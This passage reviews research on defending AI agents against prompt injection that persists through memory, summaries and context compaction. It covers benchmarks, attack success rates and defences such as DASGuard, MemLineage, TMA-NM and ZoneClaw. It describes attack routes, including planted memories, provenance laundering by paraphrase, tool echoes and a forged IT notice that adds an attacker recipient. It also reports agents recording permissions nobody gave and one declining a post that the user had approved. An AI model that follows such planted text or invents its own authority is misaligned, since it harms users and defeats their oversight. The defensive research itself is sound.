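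The filesystem in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) holds an agent's changes in a staging area. Only the user can commit them, discard them or leave them for later, and discarding them doesn't change the original files. The user has to spot any planted line, whereas DASGuard tries to spot it automatically and can save the edit without it.

### ClawTrojan and the main results

To test DASGuard, Tan and colleagues built ClawTrojan, a benchmark of attacks that unfold over several steps in an OpenClaw-style workspace. It has 362 samples, of which 339 are attacks and 23 are harmless or borderline tasks for measuring false alarms. The attacks contain 919 malicious steps, or just under three each. Each attack aims at one of four outcomes:

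- Unauthorised disclosure, where the agent reveals private information (95 samples).
- An external side effect, such as sending a message (90 samples).
- Task deviation, where the agent keeps working on the user's task but bends the result to fit a hidden rule (86 samples).
- Document falsification, where the agent puts false content in a document that later tasks may trust (68 samples).

Nothing leaves the test environment. For example, an external side effect is a change to a local file that stands in for an outbox or a ticket queue.

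GPT-5.4 is both the agent and the judge. As judge, it reads the user's request, the record of what the agent did, the changes to the workspace and the criteria for a successful attack, then labels each step compromised, partial, safe or invalid. The step ASR is the share of valid steps that are compromised. The full-chain ASR counts an attack as successful only if all its malicious steps are compromised.

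The table gives the main results, in percent, with GPT-5.4 as the agent. The last four columns show step ASR by type of outcome. ClawKeeper is a set of security plugins for OpenClaw, and PromptShield-8B is a model that detects prompt injection.

| Defence | Step ASR | Full-chain ASR | Disclosure | Side effect | Task deviation | Falsification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.5 | 89.1 | 96.5 | 95.4 | 93.3 | 97.7 |
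| ClawKeeper | 94.3 | 86.1 | 98.3 | 94.0 | 90.3 | 94.3 |
| PromptShield-8B | 88.7 | 77.9 | 95.5 | 88.9 | 84.0 | 84.1 |
| CaMeL, adapted | 74.3 | 52.5 | 90.2 | 68.5 | 68.9 | 63.6 |
| DASGuard | 15.8 | 5.9 | 12.2 | 11.1 | 14.7 | 29.0 |

The attacker succeeded in 878 of the 919 steps without a defence, 683 with the adapted CaMeL and 145 with DASGuard. Every malicious step worked in 302 attacks without a defence, 178 with the adapted CaMeL and 20 with DASGuard.

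DASGuard did worst on document falsification, where 29.0% of steps still succeeded. This fits its design, since it looks for control content, and a false figure in a status report is harder to detect because it is not an instruction.

Every defence looks better on the full-chain figure than on the step figure, but the full-chain figure can miss harm. If DASGuard stops an early step but the agent still discloses the private file at the end, the attack doesn't count as a full-chain success, although the attacker has the file.

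A step is marked partial if the defence stopped the main harmful action but left something unsafe behind, and partial steps don't count towards the ASR. These leftovers are a large part of the problem here because a later session may load them, though excluding partial steps would be reasonable for an attack that acts immediately. Tan and colleagues say that partial cases still need an audit, but their main table has no column for them. An ASR of 15.8% therefore doesn't mean that the workspace was clean after the other 84.2% of steps.

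### Which parts of DASGuard do the work

Tan and colleagues also ran DASGuard with individual parts switched off. Without source labels, the step ASR rose from 15.8% to 92.7% and the full-chain ASR from 5.9% to 82.6%. These rates are nearly as high as with no defence, so the rest of DASGuard, including the detector, reduced attack success very little without the labels.

This is strong evidence that DASGuard depends on its labels, but the size of the effect also reflects how it handles text without a label. If it treated unlabelled text as untrusted, removing the labels should have led to more blocking and more false alarms, rather than many more successful attacks. The version without labels seems to have let unlabelled text through. A deployment that lost some of its labels might do the same, like the deployed form of FIDES.

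The other parts made much less difference. The step ASR was 19.2% without M(s), the match to earlier findings, and 20.1% without any record of earlier findings. Each version had only one trial, so differences of three or four points are weak evidence. Removing that record also slightly lowered the average share of each attack chain that succeeded, from 10.1% to 9.9%.

That last experiment hints at how DASGuard treats text labelled Clean. With no record of earlier findings, no workspace file can overlap with one, so DASGuard should label every file Clean. If Clean text were exempt from sanitising, the step ASR would probably have risen by far more than four points. Either DASGuard still acts on suspicious Clean text, or most of the attacks reach it by a route where the label doesn't apply, such as tool output.

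Tan and colleagues also describe a version without the embedding score E(s), and say the result shows that matching by meaning catches attacks that rules miss. This is plausible, because detectors do badly on polite wording, but the results table has no row for that version, so there is no figure for how much E(s) contributes.

### False alarms

On the 23 harmless and borderline samples, which contain 92 steps, DASGuard had a false-positive rate of 13.0% and preserved the user's task in 87.0% of cases. These percentages only make sense as shares of the 92 steps, so DASGuard made errors on 12 of them, compared with one for GPT-5.4 without a defence and five for the adapted CaMeL. Tan and colleagues classify six of the 12 as overblocking.

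Twelve out of 92 is compatible with a true rate of about 8% to 21%. That range is probably too narrow, because steps from the same sample resemble each other. The rate in ordinary use could also be lower, since some of these tasks were designed to look security-related. Tan and colleagues suggest sending such cases to the user for review and consider the burden acceptable, but that is hard to judge from 23 samples. If the rate did carry over to ordinary work, DASGuard would interfere with roughly one harmless step in eight, which would mean many times a day for an agent that runs continuously.

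### Why the same model scores 95.5% here and 11.9% elsewhere

On CarryoverBench, 12 of 101 attacks (11.9%) succeeded against GPT-5.4 without any defence, compared with 95.5% on ClawTrojan. Both figures can be right because the benchmarks measure quite different things.

The biggest reason is how Tan and colleagues chose their attacks. They ran each new attack on undefended GPT-5.4, repaired it if it didn't produce the expected result, and then tried it on a second model, GLM-5.1. They counted an attack as stable only after it had worked, and recorded a few partial successes separately. Because they selected attacks that worked on GPT-5.4, the 95.5% ASR mostly shows that those attacks still worked when rerun. It is little evidence of how often an attack that nobody had tuned on GPT-5.4 would succeed against it.

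ClawTrojan also skips much of the planting stage, because each step starts from its own complete snapshot of the workspace, often with the poisoned text already in a file or in memory. In CarryoverBench, Xu and colleagues required the agent to save the text itself. GPT-5.4 did so in only four of the 66 tasks that involved the memory or heartbeat file, and the attack then triggered in all four. The two benchmarks' results are therefore roughly consistent on what GPT-5.4 does once poisoned text is in place.

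The scoring also differs. Xu and colleagues' rule-based program misses an attack if the agent writes the attacker's address in a form its rules don't cover. ClawTrojan's judge is more flexible and can also count a falsified document or a distorted plan, which may contain no address. But the poisoned text could influence the judge, and it is hard to say which way that would shift the result.

Tan and colleagues contrast ClawTrojan with two older benchmarks. GPT-5.4 had an ASR of zero on 949 attack cases from AgentDojo and 240 from InjecAgent, which tests whether instructions hidden in tool output can make an agent cause harm or steal data. GLM-5.1 also had an ASR of zero on both, although it completed only 7.6% of the users' tasks on AgentDojo. Tan and colleagues conclude that the attacks in the older benchmarks have become too easy for strong models to recognise.

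That seems right for these particular attacks, which are fixed and well known. But the comparison is uneven because nobody repaired the AgentDojo attacks to make them work on GPT-5.4. *AutoDojo* (2026) generates new attacks for the same kind of tasks. There, the fixed attack succeeded against DeepSeek-v4-Pro less than 10% of the time with no defence and never with the PIGuard detector. The generated attacks got through PIGuard 8.2% of the time.

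Near-zero scores on AgentDojo are even weaker evidence about stored text. Torres and colleagues tried an AgentDojo attack on five agents with long-term memory, and it failed almost every time against most of them. Their own attack used planted memories written to look like ordinary office information. These entered the same agents' memory in about 98% of attempts and changed the agents' later behaviour in about 60%.

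### How much of DASGuard's advantage is real

Tan and colleagues' selection of attacks inflates the undefended ASR, but it can't explain the gap between 95.5% and 15.8%, because both figures come from the same 919 steps. Attacks chosen because they worked once tend to do a little worse on a second run. The undefended result suggests that this accounts for a drop of about four or five percentage points, compared with DASGuard's reduction of nearly 80.

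The comparison with other defences is much less reliable, since several of the baselines are adaptations. The original StruQ combines a structured prompt with a model trained to respect it, but Tan and colleagues describe their version, which had a step ASR of 93.8%, as a prompt template in front of the agent. Their version of CaMeL checks data flow and capabilities. The original tags each value with the people allowed to read it, so it should be good at preventing disclosure, yet 90.2% of disclosure steps succeeded against the adapted version. Perhaps the adaptation lost most of that protection, or perhaps the simulated disclosures, which are writes to local files, never triggered a check on who may read them. In either case, the adapted version's 74.3% is not a fair estimate of how the original CaMeL would do.

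The same team wrote the attacks and the defence, so the rules and examples in DASGuard's detector may suit these attacks better than attacks written by others. Tan and colleagues have not tested DASGuard against attackers who know how it works.

ClawTrojan starts every step from a snapshot prepared in advance, so the agent never loads a file that DASGuard cleaned in an earlier step. ClawTrojan can therefore show that DASGuard stopped a particular step from being compromised, but not that the cleaned file would have kept a later session safe. In real use, early cleaning might well make later steps safer than the 15.8% figure suggests, but it might also leave fragments that the agent puts back together in a later session. A test that carries the same files from one session to the next, as CarryoverBench does, could measure these effects directly.

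## Keeping the source label when the agent rewrites the text

An agent usually saves a short note about a web page rather than the page's exact text, so the agent becomes the author of what is saved. For example, a page might recommend resuming a particular saved workflow whenever someone sets up a monitor, and the agent's note may say that the user resumes that workflow when setting up monitors. The note then presents a stranger's suggestion as the user's habit, which Xu, Xiao and colleagues call provenance laundering.

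Laundering gets around several defences at once. The untrusted label stays with the page because the note is a separate entry. The agent's signature on the note is valid, so checking it doesn't reveal the attack. A scanner like DASGuard's has less to detect if the rewriting has removed the commanding tone. To stop the attack, the harness has to work out that the note came from the page and copy the page's label to it.

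### How often the source disappears

Xu, Xiao and colleagues measured laundering by splitting each test into two tasks. In the first, the agent reads outside material and a language model condenses it into a memory. In the second, the agent retrieves the memory and may take a risky action the user hasn't asked for. The researchers counted a memory as laundered if it presented outside material as the user's history, an established workflow or something like a confirmation.

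The table gives results, in percent, for six memory-writing models. The synthetic set has 30 attacks written from templates, and the AgentDojo set has 96 built around that benchmark's tools.

| Memory writer | Synthetic: laundered | Synthetic: attack succeeded | AgentDojo: laundered | AgentDojo: attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 86.7 | 26.7 | 95.8 | 5.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.7 | 86.7 | 99.0 | 8.3 |
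| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 56.7 | 100 | 10.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100 | 93.3 | 100 | 49.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 12.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 90.0 | 80.0 | 96.9 | 5.2 |

These rates are close to a worst case. The prompt contained a request for a helpful memory but no instruction to keep track of sources. All six models are also small, open and from 2024 or earlier, and a current model might keep more of the context.

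The low success rates on AgentDojo are not very reassuring either. With Mistral's memories, 5.2% of the attacks succeeded, but none of the 24 legitimate actions did, so the memories may have been too poor for the agent to act on. A more capable agent could still read the laundered notes later.

### Why checking the finished summary is too late

Xu, Xiao and colleagues tried two filters on the finished memories. A phrase filter looked for typical injection wording, such as requests to ignore earlier instructions. A content filter looked for web addresses and for words about payments, passwords or deletion.

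When Qwen2.5-14B wrote the memories, the phrase filter stopped no attacks, and 93.3% succeeded on the synthetic set and 49.0% on AgentDojo. The content filter cut these rates to 20.0% and 28.1%, but it also blocked half of the legitimate actions in the synthetic set. It made no difference on a separate set of more indirect attacks, 93.3% of which still succeeded.

Both filters are simple word lists, so a trained detector might do better. Laundering is only part of the reason they fail. In another test, the phrase filter missed 60.9% of the attacks in 1,824 malicious web pages that the agent had stored without rewriting.

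Checking the summary for traces of an outside source didn't help, because they were already gone. Asking the memory writer to mention the source didn't help either; the agent could read where the text came from and still acted on it. With Qwen2.5-3B, successful attacks rose from 26 to 29 out of 30 on the synthetic set and from 8 to 21 out of 96 on AgentDojo, perhaps because the more careful prompt also preserved more of the attacker's details.

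### The same problem inside a long session

Agents also rewrite text when the harness compacts a conversation that has grown too long for the model to read. A model summarises the earlier turns, and the agent continues from the summary. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and Codex. Every time, the harness inserted the summary as a message from the user. A defence that trusts user messages by default would trust everything in the summary, including any text that came from web pages or emails.

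They tested this with Progent, a defence that reads the latest user message and derives a list of permitted tool calls from it. In banking tasks with a planted instruction, Progent permitted the attacker's payment in 17 of 30 cases when the summary was a user message, and in none of 28 when the same summary was a tool result.

Progent usually derives its list once per session, but Fei and colleagues had it make a new list for each request. They did this because the agent completed only 7 of 60 second tasks with a fixed list, compared with 41 of 60 with a new one. Developers whose agents handle more than one request therefore have a practical reason to make a new list each time, even though that arrangement is vulnerable.

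GPT-4o mini wrote the summaries in that experiment. The more recent GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.5 were much better at spotting planted instructions, but did much worse with plain data. When a summary kept the attacker's account or address from a planted instruction, they flagged it in 219 of 220 cases.

In one test, the user gives the landlord's account number and asks what a notice says. The notice comes from the attacker and gives a different account number, but contains no instructions. After compaction, the user asks the agent to pay the rent. Progent allowed payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases when one model derived the permissions from the summary, and in 59% when another model did. It never allowed that payment when the permissions were derived from the user's own messages.

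Better summaries can only help so much here. Fei and colleagues prove a limit for any check that sees text but has no separate record of who wrote which part:

p(genuine) − p(forged) ≤ TV

Here p(genuine) and p(forged) are the chances that the check accepts a value from a genuine record and from a forged one. TV, the total variation distance, measures how different the text from genuine records looks from the text from forged ones. It runs from 0 if they look exactly alike to 1 if they never look alike. If TV is 0.2, for example, a check that accepts 95% of genuine records must accept at least 75% of forged ones.

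Planted instructions are fairly easy to flag because real documents rarely contain anything similar. But a false account number in an ordinary notice looks much like a real one, so even a stronger model can't tell them apart.

Source labels overcome this limit only if the sources differ. They can distinguish an account number the user gave from one in a notice, but not a genuine notice from a forged one if both arrive by email, unless the harness can authenticate the sender.

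Fei and colleagues propose that the agent read the summary while Progent bases its check on the user's own messages. The harness authenticates these messages on arrival and copies them unchanged. If a message is missing, altered or out of order, Progent permits nothing.

In 40 attacked episodes, seven attacks succeeded when the summary was presented as a user message, and none succeeded with this fix. Presenting the summary as a tool result without the fix also stopped every attack, and the agent completed nearly as many tasks (18, against 19 when the fix was added). Correcting the summary's label therefore accounted for most of the benefit in this test.

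OpenAI made a similar correction in October 2026 to Guardian, the reviewer in Codex that checks actions against what the user authorised. Guardian now attributes compaction summaries to the assistant, though it was already fairly robust before the change. When Fei and colleagues added the attacker's call to compacted sessions, the old and new versions each approved 2 of 33 calls in tasks where the user had told the agent to follow a notice, and none of 18 in other tasks.

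Laundering can happen without an attacker. Fei and colleagues cite a Codex user's report that a summary presented the assistant's own plan as authorised by the user. They also cite two studies of long-term memory. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) describes memories that keep a claim but lose the limits on who may act on it, and Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026) found that models recorded permissions nobody had given, even in ordinary runs. A defence that only checks for malicious text would miss these mistakes.

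### A claim has no more authority than its least trusted source

Copying text unchanged is practical for the user's messages, which are usually short. It defeats the purpose of a memory, which has to condense what the agent has read. Xu, Xiao and colleagues therefore set a rule for what a summary may inherit:

authority(claim) ≤ min{authority(source 1), …, authority(source n)}

Each claim in a note is labelled according to the sources that support it. Suppose a note records that the user wants to pay invoices on the 15th, and also records a supplier's new account number from the supplier's website. The payment date keeps the authority of the user's history, while the account number has only the authority of an outside page. If the note had a single label, the harness would have to either distrust the date or trust the account number.

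Tool output follows the same rule. A trusted tool that reads a stranger's web page returns untrusted text, because the tool's identity shows only which program returned it. An exception requires a recorded event, such as the user's confirmation, that covers the same user, target, type of risk and scope. For example, confirming a payment to one account doesn't make another account trustworthy.

The rule resembles Biba's low-water mark and the stricter-label rule in FIDES, but PPMF applies it to individual claims in a memory, and its action gate then uses the result. This requires linking each claim to the source that supports it. PPMF uses explicit references to stored memories where it has them, and otherwise matches concrete values such as account numbers, file names and web addresses. If several memories match, it uses the least trusted one. Matching values should work well for an account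 number, which is useless unless the agent copies it exactly. It is less clear how it would work for a vague preference that the agent has rewritten several times.

### MemLineage: passing labels along strong links

Ouyang and Hou try to measure how much each source contributed. When the agent writes a memory, MemLineage links it to the entries the agent had just retrieved and gives each link a weight between 0 and 1. It then sets the new entry's label from its parents:

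trust(note) = max over parents of [weight > τ] × trust(parent)

The numbers run from 0 for trusted to 3 for external, so a larger number means less trust. The bracket equals 1 if the link's weight is above the threshold τ and 0 otherwise. The note therefore takes the least trusted label among its strongly linked parents. If no link's weight is above τ, the note is labelled trusted (0).

An example with five rewritings shows what can go wrong. The agent summarises an external page, then its own summary, and so on. The weight starts at 0.9 and falls by 30% at each step, while the threshold stays at 0.30.

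| Rewriting | Link weight | Above 0.30? | Label of the new note |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | Yes | External |
| 2 | 0.63 | Yes | External |
| 3 | 0.44 | Yes | External |
| 4 | 0.31 | Yes | External |
| 5 | 0.22 | No | Trusted |

The fifth note is fully trusted even though all its content may come from the original page, and any note based only on it will be trusted too. A higher threshold removes the label sooner because more links fall below it. At 0.50, the label disappears at the third rewriting. Testing a threshold on a single summary is therefore misleading if the agent will later summarise its own summaries. Of the thresholds Ouyang and Hou tested, only 0.10 and 0 kept the label through all five steps.

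They chose the falling weights in advance and had a scripted judge supply them, so the example doesn't show that real weights fall like this. Each weight compares a note with the one just before it, and there is no obvious reason why the fifth summary should resemble the fourth less than the first resembles the page. But the label can disappear without a steady decline, because a single low weight anywhere in the chain is enough to remove it if the chain is the note's only connection to the page.

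Ouyang and Hou prove that an untrusted label reaches the last note on a path if every link has a weight above the threshold, because each note then inherits the label from the one before it. How much protection this gives depends on how the weights are set, and they describe three methods for setting them.

The simplest method assigns a weight of 1 to every entry the agent has just retrieved, whether or not the agent used it. The second uses a separate language model to score each entry's influence. The third reads the main model's internal attention weights, which most commercial models don't make available, and the paper leaves testing this method to later work.

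The scoring model has to read the attacker's text, so the attacker could word that text to get a low score. MemLineage puts the text inside a data structure, limits its length, and tells the scoring model to treat it as data. These measures may help, but they still rely on the model to follow an instruction.

A failed connection to the scoring model can also remove the untrusted label. When the connection fails, MemLineage assigns a low weight, which Ouyang and Hou describe as the safe choice. Under their own rule, however, the label stays only if that weight is above the threshold.

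The main results avoid all this by giving every link a weight of 1. In one test with live models, an agent summarised an outside document in one session and used the summary in another. Without a defence, GPT-5.3-Codex took the planted action in 5 of 20 trials and GPT-5.4 mini in 2 of 10. With MemLineage, the planted action did not go through for either model. GPT-5.2 never attempted the action in any condition. There were few trials, but the label survived a real summary and a change of session.

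Even with full weights, MemLineage needs a record of a note's parent. When Ouyang and Hou had the agent write a note with no recorded parent, the harmful action went ahead. A stricter mode blocks sensitive actions based on such notes, but it also blocks a reminder that the user saved directly, because it has no parent either.

### TMA-NM: fixing authority when the agent writes

Louck argues that authority shouldn't depend on anything that rewriting can change, such as a memory's wording or the strength of its links. TMA-NM is designed to resist three ways of laundering a source. The agent can summarise untrusted text in its own words. A trusted tool can return text that an attacker wrote, which Louck calls a tool echo. An attacker can also plant the same claim in several places, so the copies seem to confirm one another.

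TMA-NM has four mechanisms:

1. It decides what an entry may do when the agent writes it, based on the channel labels described earlier. Only text from the user or a trusted tool may justify an action.
2. It passes the untrusted label to everything derived from untrusted text. A tool's output is trusted only if the tool is on an approved list and everything passed to the tool was trusted. TMA-NM doesn't need to know what happens inside the tool.
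3. It lets an untrusted value justify an action if at least two independent trusted sources support it, or if the user approves that specific action.
4. It records its decisions in a tamper-evident log.

Copies of a web page don't count under the corroboration rule, because none of them is a trusted source. Two trusted sources count as independent only if they have separate identities and administrators and don't draw on the same data. A company's supplier register and its bank would probably qualify, but two services from the same provider would not. In a test with two compromised sources that shared an administrator, 67% of attacks succeeded when TMA-NM only counted sources, and none succeeded when it also checked whether the sources were independent.

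The user's approval is valid once, and only for the tool, value and amount the user approved. If the account number changes between approval and payment, the approval no longer applies.

Louck also switched off individual mechanisms. Without the origin labels, attacks succeeded as often as with no defence. Without the corroboration rule, no attack succeeded, but the share of tasks completed fell from 96% to 77%. The corroboration rule therefore helps mainly by letting the agent use outside information that would otherwise be blocked.

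### What the three theorems prove

Louck calls a defence malleable if laundering can raise a memory's authority without the consent of the user or a trusted source. The three theorems concern a simplified agent that writes memories, retrieves them and acts:

- A defence that judges memories by their content, or by links that rewriting can change, is malleable and allows an unsafe action.
- Without origin labels set at the time of writing, an unsafe action is possible.
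- With origin labels that laundering can't change, plus the corroboration rule, no unsafe action is possible.

A program called a model checker tested these claims by going through every state the simplified agent can reach. This agent has three memory slots, at most two sessions, and a threshold of two trusted sources. For the third theorem, the checker covered all 3,270 states. For the first, it found a short counterexample in which the agent writes untrusted text, paraphrases it and acts on it.

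A counterexample in a small model is enough to show that a design can fail. A safety result is harder to generalise, because a larger system could have problems that don't appear with three memories. Louck partly addresses this by having the checker confirm that no single step leads from a safe state to an unsafe one, even when the agent would never reach that safe state. Louck then argues by hand that the result extends to any number of memories and sessions, and leaves a full machine-checked proof to future work.

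The main limitation of the model used in the proof is probably how it treats paraphrasing, rather than its size. In the model, paraphrasing changes the wording and links of an existing entry but keeps its recorded origin. A real agent often writes a new entry, and the harness has to decide which origin to record. The proof shows that correct labels keep the agent safe, but labelling a summary correctly is a large part of the original problem.

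The second theorem is also narrow in scope, since it shows that this design fails without origin labels but not that every possible defence needs them. Fei and colleagues prove a limit that is more general in this respect, because it covers any check that works from text alone, however large the system.

### How the two approaches compare in tests

Louck compared TMA-NM with stand-ins for three other kinds of defence on eight models from six companies, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded. The laundering column shows the average for the three kinds of laundering.

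| Defence | Direct attack | Laundering |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84 | 68 |
| Trust score based on content | 0 | 68 |
| Lineage, in the style of MemLineage | 0 | 47 |
| Information-flow control, in the style of CaMeL and FIDES | 84 | 68 |
| TMA-NM | 0 | 0 |

TMA-NM stopped all 192 attempts of each kind, so the true success rate of attacks like these is unlikely to be above about 2%. It also stopped 1,152 attempts based on four published attacks; without a defence, 38.2% of those attempts succeeded. These are good results for TMA-NM, but the comparison is much weaker evidence about its rivals, because Louck wrote all the stand-ins for them.

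The lineage stand-in did well against planted copies because they kept their links to untrusted text. Nearly all its failures came from summaries and tool echoes. Given the 47% average, about 70% of those attacks would have succeeded, roughly as many as with no defence.

For summaries, this happens because the stand-in loses the link when the agent paraphrases a page, and then treats the note as trusted. MemLineage also trusts notes without strong links by default, but in its main configuration every retrieved entry keeps a link of weight 1, however much the agent changes the wording, so that configuration should have kept the untrusted label.

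In another of Louck's tests, the lineage defence allowed 24.4% of blatant attacks because it accepted memories as justification for actions even when it had correctly identified those memories as untrusted. MemLineage's gate is designed to refuse such actions. The 47% figure therefore shows the risk that links can disappear, but it does not measure how well MemLineage works.

The criticism about tool echoes is stronger. If a trusted tool returns an attacker's text and the harness labels the result as trusted, even a perfect link passes on the wrong label. In Louck's tests, the stricter "deny" default stopped every paraphrase attack but let through 74% of the tool echoes. MemLineage has no separate label for the output of audited tools, so a harness could easily label it as trusted.

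### Losing the label or spreading it too far

MemLineage's weights are meant to keep unrelated text from making a note untrusted. As with Biba's low-water mark, if every piece of text in view counts as a source, an unrelated email can make a note about the user's travel plans untrusted, so the note can't justify a booking. With weights, the system could ignore sources that had little influence, but it might also ignore one that mattered.

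TMA-NM avoids weak links by labelling everything derived from untrusted text, but this still requires knowing what a note was derived from. Louck acknowledges that it is hard to tell which retrieved value a model used, and that an agent could internally combine several harmless-looking fragments into a dangerous value. One of the supporting experiments identified the source by matching text, which a reworded value could evade.

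If TMA-NM instead treats everything the agent has read as a source, it behaves much like MemLineage with every weight set to 1, and the two designs differ less than the benchmark suggests. TMA-NM's main additions are then its stricter treatment of tool output and its corroboration rule, which lets untrusted information become useful again.

Labelling individual values may be a better compromise than labelling whole notes. In a test by Ouyang and Hou with trusted and untrusted text in the same context, a blanket label blocked all 13 useful actions, while checking the source of each value allowed nine and still stopped every value from the attacker. But these were scripted cases in which the harness already had the source of each value.

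In *Ghost in the Agent*, Cai, Tang and colleagues (2026) address the harder problem of finding the source when the text no longer records it. Their system, NeuroTaint, examines an agent's log after a run and builds a graph connecting outside text to later actions. It compares meanings as well as words, so it can connect a page to a paraphrase of it. It also saves source labels with memories to follow them into later sessions.

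NeuroTaint also looks for influence that doesn't involve copied text. A web page might persuade an agent to use a different tool without any of the page's text appearing in the tool call, so matching account numbers and web addresses would miss the influence. If NeuroTaint finds no similar text, it replaces the page with neutral content and assesses whether the agent would still have taken the action. If not, the page probably influenced the decision.

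On 400 scenarios from 20 agent frameworks, NeuroTaint found 93.5% of the real connections, and 92.1% of the connections it reported were real. Its F1 score, which combines the two rates, was 0.928, compared with 0.522 for FIDES. But Cai and colleagues built the benchmark themselves, and it includes flows between sessions, which FIDES's developers don't claim it tracks.

NeuroTaint works after the agent has acted, so it can't prevent a payment. It would also be a leaky gate, because it misses about one connection in fifteen even when attackers aren't trying to evade it. It seems better suited to checking whether a harness's labels reach the right notes, and to finding the source of a harmful action once someone has noticed it.

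## Storing outside claims without letting them steer the agent

Once the harness has identified a note as coming from outside, it can keep the note but give it no authority, so that the agent remembers the claim but can't use it to justify an action. Deleting the note is also safe, but an assistant that reads its owner's email is supposed to learn things from email.

Ordinary agents don't make this distinction. In *ZoneClaw*, Ma, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured how much a line in memory influences an agent's work. They added a harmless instruction to the memory of an OpenClaw-style agent running GPT-5.5, telling it to include a short section called "Risk and Assumption Review" in suitable documents. Then they gave the agent 30 office tasks.

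| Condition | Tasks where the section appeared | Quality criteria met |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of the section | 0/30 | 46.4% |
| Convention in memory | 14/30 | 43.5% |
| Convention in memory, user's instruction overrides it | 0/30 | 48.1% |
| Convention in memory, plus a stored policy limiting unrequested additions | 4/30 | 47.3% |

There was no attack for the model to notice here, so the 14 tasks reflect the weight it gave to a line simply because the line was in memory. The user's instruction overrode the line every time, but users can only override a line they know about. With a general policy, which a user could write in advance, the section still appeared in four tasks.

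Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, more directly separated remembering a claim from treating it as authority to act. They wrote pairs of histories containing the same claim, such as that the user lives in Seattle, stated by the user in one history and by a third party in the other. Only the user's own statement should allow the agent to update the user's profile. Seven models then received the claim as a memory, along with a task that depended on it. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the models took the action.

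| What the model saw | Action not authorised | Action authorised |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 50.3 | 49.4 |
| The claim, with its source in the text | 40.5 | 53.6 |
| The claim, with a general warning about unreliable memory | 26.2 | 26.1 |
| The claim, with an authority label | 5.8 | 53.9 |
| The claim, with both source and label | 2.7 | 53.9 |

The general warning made the models take fewer actions of every kind, whereas the labels mainly reduced unauthorised ones. With only the label, GPT-5.4 mini still took 33.1% of the unauthorised actions, while each of the other six models took less than 2%. In a full pipeline, where a model also had to work out the labels, unauthorised actions fell from 59 of 350 to none, and the agent completed as many authorised tasks as before.

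So labels in the model's input can work, but only to the extent that the model follows them. ZoneClaw instead keeps unpromoted claims out of the acting model's input.

### Three zones and four roles

ZoneClaw divides the agent's memory files into three zones:

- The policy zone is AGENTS.md. The user writes it, and no part of the agent may edit it.
- The trusted zone is MEMORY.md and TOOLS.md. It holds facts that the user has confirmed or that the agent has checked, and the agent may use them to fill in the details of a vague request.
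- The untrusted zone is a new file, OBSERVATIONS.md. It holds claims from emails, web pages and other outside content, each with its source.

Four roles share the agent's work, each with its own context and tools.

| Role | Job | Memory files it loads | Memory files it may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Splits the user's request into subtasks and delegates them | AGENTS.md, MEMORY.md, TOOLS.md | None |
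| Observer | Reads outside content and records claims | TOOLS.md, OBSERVATIONS.md | OBSERVATIONS.md |
| Gatekeeper | Decides which claims to promote | All four | MEMORY.md, TOOLS.md |
| Executor | Carries out the subtasks, including outward actions | AGENTS.md, MEMORY.md, TOOLS.md | None |

No role is meant both to read outside content and to act on the outside world. CaMeL similarly separates a privileged model from a quarantined one, but here the separation also determines what later sessions load. The Observer can't see AGENTS.md or MEMORY.md, which the Gatekeeper checks claims against, so even if it misreports a claim, it can't tailor the wording to pass the check.

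An attacker's claim has to cross three boundaries to steer the agent. It crosses the persistence boundary when the Observer saves it in the untrusted zone, the authority boundary when the Gatekeeper promotes it to the trusted zone, and the action boundary when the Planner or Executor uses it to decide what to do. ZoneClaw deliberately lets claims cross the persistence boundary and puts its main check at the authority boundary.

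### A contract number and a mail rule

In one of Ma and colleagues' scenarios, the user asks the agent to review a supplier's marketplace listing, which includes a contract number. The Observer records the number and its source. The Gatekeeper compares the claim with the policy and the trusted files, finds no reason to withhold it, and copies it to MEMORY.md. When the user later asks for a purchasing summary, the Planner has the number and the Executor includes it.

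In another scenario, an email posing as an IT notice claims that certain outgoing mail must include an extra recipient, whose address belongs to the attacker. In the trial that Ma and colleagues describe in detail, the Observer saved this rule with its source and a note to verify it before changing how mail goes out. The Gatekeeper promoted five useful entries from the same inbox but not the rule, because it would change how the agent sends mail. In the next session, the user asked the agent to send a colleague a status update. The Planner had not received the rule, so the message went only to the colleague.

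Ma and colleagues describe promotion as a cross-check against content the attacker can't write. That description fits the mail rule, which nothing in the trusted files supported, but it fits the contract number less well, because the number is new and the trusted files can't confirm it either. In practice, the Gatekeeper seems to promote a fact that conflicts with nothing and changes no behaviour, and to require support only when a claim would change what the agent does. TMA-NM's corroboration rule is stricter, because it covers outside facts as well as procedures.

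The looser test lets the agent learn from what it reads, but it gives little protection against false facts, because a wrong contract number, for example, looks just like a right one.

### Six successes in 480 trials

Ma and colleagues tested four scenarios. In two of them, the planted claim adds a hidden side effect to a task that otherwise succeeds, either an extra email recipient or a copy of a status update in a second chat channel. In the other two, the claim sends the agent to a fake documentation site or the wrong shop, so a successful attack also makes the answer wrong.

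Each trial had two sessions. In the first, an agent encountered the attacker's content while doing a legitimate job, which arrived either as a chat request or as a scheduled task in HEARTBEAT.md. In the second, a fresh agent started with only the saved files. There were 15 trials for each combination of scenario, setting and model, for a total of 480.

ZoneClaw reduced the number of successful attacks from 372 without a defence (77.5%) to six (1.3%). All six were on Qwen3.7-Plus in the documentation scenario, where three of 15 attacks succeeded in each setting (20%). No attack succeeded in the 360 ZoneClaw trials on Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2. Ma and colleagues traced claims across the boundaries only for Sonnet, so it is unclear whether Qwen's Gatekeeper promoted the false notice or the attack took another route.

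The agent completed the user's task in 458 of the 480 trials. The side-effect scenarios give the fairest comparison, because an attack there doesn't prevent the task from succeeding. In those scenarios, the agent completed 231 of 240 tasks with ZoneClaw and 233 without it. One failure came from the split into roles. The user had told the agent to post an update without further approval, but the Executor had no access to that message and declined to post.

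The 77.5% is probably higher than an attacker could expect in ordinary use. In the email scenario, for instance, the user asks the agent to update its memory from unread mail, which makes planting much easier.

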